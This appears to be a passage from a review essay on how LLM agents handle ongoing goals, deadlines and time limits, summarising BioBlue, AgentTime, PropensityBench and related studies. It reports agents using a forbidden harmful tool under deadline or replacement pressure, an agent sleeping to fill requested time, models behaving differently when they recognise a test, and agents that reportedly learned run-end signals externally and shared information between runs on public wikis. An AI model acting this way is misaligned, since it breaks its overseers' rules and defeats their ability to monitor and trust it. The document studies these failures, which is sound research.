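| Balance two harvests | failed | failed without a hint that balance pays, mostly succeeded with it |

Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, explain why they prefer single runs to averages. Failures begin at different steps, and one run may inflate the first level while another inflates the second, so an average would make the two look balanced. This is a good reason not to average the levels, but they could still have counted the runs that failed. They say only that failures were frequent and that some runs succeeded to the end.

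The published extracts do show when the failures began. In these three runs, GPT-4o mini kept one level near its target and let the other run away:

| Run | Runaway begins | Amount eaten per step after that | Excess over the target at step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial 2 | step 67 | 5 | 131 |
| Trial 4 | step 42 | 3 to 10 in the published steps | 227 |
| Trial 6 | step 8, faster from step 31 | rises in steps of 5 to 325, with a few pauses | 10,978 |

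In trial 2, the level was 48 above its target at step 62. The model mostly waited, as it should, and the excess fell to 31 within four steps. Then the model began eating 5 potatoes a step. According to Pihlakas and colleagues, a model that starts failing this way usually doesn't recover.

### Why the level ran away

Pihlakas and Kuriakose offer four possible explanations:

- Repetition: the model continues the pattern of its own recent answers instead of following the instructions.
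- A default to maximizing: when the model is unsure, it falls back on the assumption that more is always better.
- Adding up goals: if training rewarded a simple sum of several aims, a model could do well by pursuing one and neglecting the rest.
- Drift: a long, monotonous task gradually changes the model's internal state, and its answers become more extreme.

The experiments can rule out a simple lack of memory, because the model could read the whole history of each run at once. The models also seem to have understood the task, since they often did it correctly for tens of steps. The experiments can't distinguish between the four explanations.

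The models were not maximizing their reward, although Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare their failures to those of a runaway optimizer. GPT-4o mini lost reward by overeating, whereas the merchant that lingered with the bandits earned points for doing so. An agent that maximized reward would have kept both levels near 100.

Repetition is the explanation that best fits the published numbers. In trial 6, the amounts rise by 5 at a time (15, 20, 25, 30, 35), as if the model were continuing a number sequence. Near the end of trial 4, they fall by 1 at a time from 10 to 3, although the level is more than 200 too high and the right amount is zero. In one run of the field task, GPT-4o mini harvested 2, 3 and 4 potatoes in rotation while the field stayed full.

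Repetition alone does not explain why both models could keep a single level, because that task also produces a long record of past answers. A later abstract of *BioBlue* favours repetition as an explanation but does not answer this question.

The wording of the instructions may also have contributed. They mention a target but end by telling the model to "optimise for the best rewards", so it has a command to maximize as well as a duty to maintain. A plain instruction to keep both levels in a stated range, and otherwise do nothing, might work better. Wording clearly matters, since the hint about balance improved results in the harvesting task, although GPT-4o mini still put everything into one harvest in at least one run even with the hint.

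A limit enforced outside the model would not depend on wording. The harvesting task allowed at most 10 units a step, while the task with two levels had no maximum. With the same cap, GPT-4o mini could have eaten at most 1,000 potatoes in 100 steps, so the excess could not have approached 10,978.

Vending-Bench, another long test of older models, had them run a simulated vending machine business. Every model had runs that failed badly, for example because it forgot orders or misread delivery schedules, and it rarely recovered. The failures showed no clear link to when the model's context window filled up.

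### Meeting a deadline without a clock

An agent can keep to a deadline only if it knows roughly how much time is left. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had pairs of agents negotiate a job offer within 240, 300 or 360 seconds. The agents had no clock, but they knew that each message used up time at a rate of 150 words a minute.

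With GPT-5.1-chat-latest, a model that OpenAI has since replaced, the results depended heavily on how the agents learned about the limit:

| What the agents knew | Negotiations that ended in a deal |
|---|---|
| the time limit, stated once at the start | 4% |
| the time limit, and the seconds left at every turn | 32% |
| a limit of 5 to 9 messages instead of a time limit | 98% to 100% |

The agents could have met even the shortest time limit, 240 seconds. An average message had about 93 words and took 37 seconds, so they had time for six messages. When the limit was five messages, 99% of negotiations ended in a deal. The agents could therefore reach an agreement quickly, but they did not convert seconds into messages.

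The countdown multiplied the odds that the other side would accept an offer of the same value by about six, but it did not make the agents' offers more generous. In follow-up tests in May 2026, repeating the original limit at every turn did not reliably help, and asking agents to estimate the time themselves helped some models and hurt others. Phrases that conveyed urgency sometimes worked better than a countdown in seconds.

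Results like these also depend on how a test measures time. *CoworkerBench* (2026) discusses Gaia2, a benchmark in which the time a model takes to write its answer counts against the deadline. When that delay was removed, one model's success on urgent tasks rose from 0% to 34.4%. A model may therefore miss a deadline in Gaia2 because its server is slow. *CoworkerBench* avoids this by counting each turn as 30 simulated seconds for every model.

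### Working for a set time and stopping

In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) tested newer models that could look at a clock. They gave agents 222 tasks in programming, research and computer use, and asked them to work on each "for a full" number of minutes or hours. This instruction is a maintenance obligation with an end time, so an agent that finishes early and stops has not followed it, even though it would have met an ordinary deadline.

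Each agent did every task three times, each with a different duration, such as 1.25, 5 and 20 minutes. All three models are from 2026, though newer versions have appeared.

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped within 5% of the requested time | 4% | 39% | 63% |
| Stopped earlier | 55% | 13% | 3% |
| Stopped later | 41% | 48% | 34% |
| Increase in working time when asked to work 16 times as long | 1.9 times | 5.0 times | 12.1 times |

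Fable mostly worked for as long as the task needed, regardless of how long it was told to work. On the longest requests it stopped early in 89% of runs, typically after less than a third of the requested time. It treated the instruction like an achievement obligation and stopped once it assessed the task as done. Fable followed the instruction poorly, but its early stopping is evidence against the worry that a capable agent will use any spare time to check finished work.

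The evidence is weaker for work without a natural end, such as improving a program's score. When asked to spend 16 times as long on such tasks, Fable worked about 8 times as long, compared with 1.6 times on other tasks. If more effort always improves the result, the requested time becomes the main limit on the work.

GPT-6 Astra followed the requested times much more closely, but it sometimes used up the time by sleeping. In 14 of the 158 runs that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko reviewed, the agent issued an explicit command to sleep after it appeared to have finished. This may be the most sensible response to a request for an hour's work on a ten-minute task, but a user who wanted a full hour of improvements would not get it.

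Only 41 of the 1,991 runs, about 2%, continued until a hidden cutoff at twice the longest time requested for the task. Some of these agents may still have been struggling to finish the task. A program outside the agents' control ended the runs at the cutoff, whether or not the task was finished.

Agents are worse at estimating time than at reading it from a clock. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) asked models how long a task would take them, and their answers were 5 to 10 times too high. Their estimates after the task were even further off. The newer models in *AgentTime* also tended to overestimate beforehand. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko removed clues about time from the record of a finished run, the typical error in estimating its length grew by a factor of 1.9 for Fable, 2.5 for Astra and 5 for Sol. A deadline in an agent's instructions therefore works better if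 the agent can also see a clock.

### A deadline as pressure to break a rule

A deadline can also give an agent a reason to violate some other duty. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) measures how often agents use a forbidden tool under pressure to finish a task. The agent has a safe tool and a forbidden one, and its instructions explain the serious harm the forbidden one would do. The safe tool always returns an error, so the agent can obey only by leaving the task unfinished.

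The agent first gets up to 12 turns without pressure. It then receives up to 12 messages, each more insistent than the last, with up to 12 turns after each. The pressure in a given run is of one kind, such as lack of time, financial losses, scarce resources or a threat to replace the agent. The table shows how often agents used the forbidden tool:

| Model | Without pressure | With pressure, all kinds | With time pressure |
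|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 12.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 15.9% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 44.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 80.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 81.8% |
| Average of 12 models | 18.6% | 46.9% | 46.4% |

All 12 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have replaced them. Time pressure had about the same effect as the other kinds of pressure, which averaged between 42.8% and 49.0%.

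These figures don't isolate the effect of a deadline, because the messages about time combine a nearer deadline with larger losses from delay, more urgent wording, extra resources and closer monitoring, and they come from increasingly senior people. On average, 23% of the failures came right after the first and mildest message. The most distant deadline in the benchmark is more than six months away, so it gives little reason to hurry.

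The difference in run length also weakens the comparison with the unpressured runs. An agent under pressure gets up to 156 turns instead of 12, and a single use of the forbidden tool counts as a failure. Small risks add up over many rounds, as they did for the rover's battery. If GPT-4o's risk of 4.7% stayed the same in each of 13 rounds, and the rounds were independent, it would fail in 46.5% of runs, almost exactly the observed rate. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the same calculation gives 39%, half the observed rate, so the messages or the repeated errors probably made that model more likely to break the rule. A test with 156 turns and no pressure would help separate the effect of pressure from that of run length.

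When Sehwag and colleagues asked the models whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tool, the models answered "no" more than 99% of the time, so ignorance of the rule does not explain the failures. The average failure rate rose from 46.9% to 64.2% when the tools had harmless-sounding names, although the warnings stayed the same. *Crumbling Under Pressure* (Sehwag and Siegel, 2025) gives the example of calling a tool "use_synthetic_data" instead of "use_fake_data".

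The right response was to give up, as the rover does when its failure condition is met. Agents could do so, and did in about 20% of rounds on average, but the next message repeated the instruction to do the task. The deadline came closer but never passed, so it added urgency without ending the duty. A deadline that ended the task would have let the agent comply with the prohibition and stop.

Later studies also look for pressure within the task itself. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) counts approaching deadlines, small budgets and unreliable tools as pressure of this kind, and argues that agents then justify violations as a way of helping the user. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) compares violations in simulated economies that arise from the task alone with those that follow a user's request or pressure from another character:

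| Model | Task alone | User's request | Pressure from another character |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 11.4% | 11.3% | 9.4% |
| GLM-5 | 10.1% | 7.7% | 7.8% |
| o3-mini | 18.0% | 34.4% | 33.2% |

The older o3-mini violated the rules almost twice as often under pressure, much as it did in *PropensityBench*, where its rate rose from 15.6% to 33.2%. The two newer models did not get worse under pressure, but they broke rules in about a tenth of cases even without it. Newer models may therefore be less affected by insistent messages, although this comparison does not test deadlines separately.

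### From simulated tasks to real ones

According to Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, how much a failure in a simulation reveals about real use depends on whether a similar situation could plausibly arise and whether the model acts in the test as it would outside it. A model that recognizes a test may behave differently, possibly without mentioning that it has noticed.

*BioBlue* and *PropensityBench* show that such failures can happen, but their percentages are not estimates of how often they happen in ordinary use. *BioBlue* begins its instructions by telling the model that it lives in a simulation, and few businesses would let a language model control a level with no maximum and no alarm. In *PropensityBench*, the safe tool never works and the dangerous one is always available, whereas a careful operator would remove the dangerous tool. An agent might also break the rule more often in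 a test because it assumes that nothing real is at stake, or less often because it suspects that someone is watching.

*AgentTime* comes closer to real conditions because it ran its agents in Claude Code and Codex, the same programs customers use, and timed them with a real clock. Its results on when agents stop are therefore a better guide to practice, at least for these models and similar tasks.

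Some evidence also comes from outside such tests. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite a public investigation of agents that apparently came from OpenAI's internal runs. These agents reportedly used an external signal to learn when their runs would end, and shared information between runs on public wikis. Their instructions did not need to mention a deadline for the end of the run to affect what they did.
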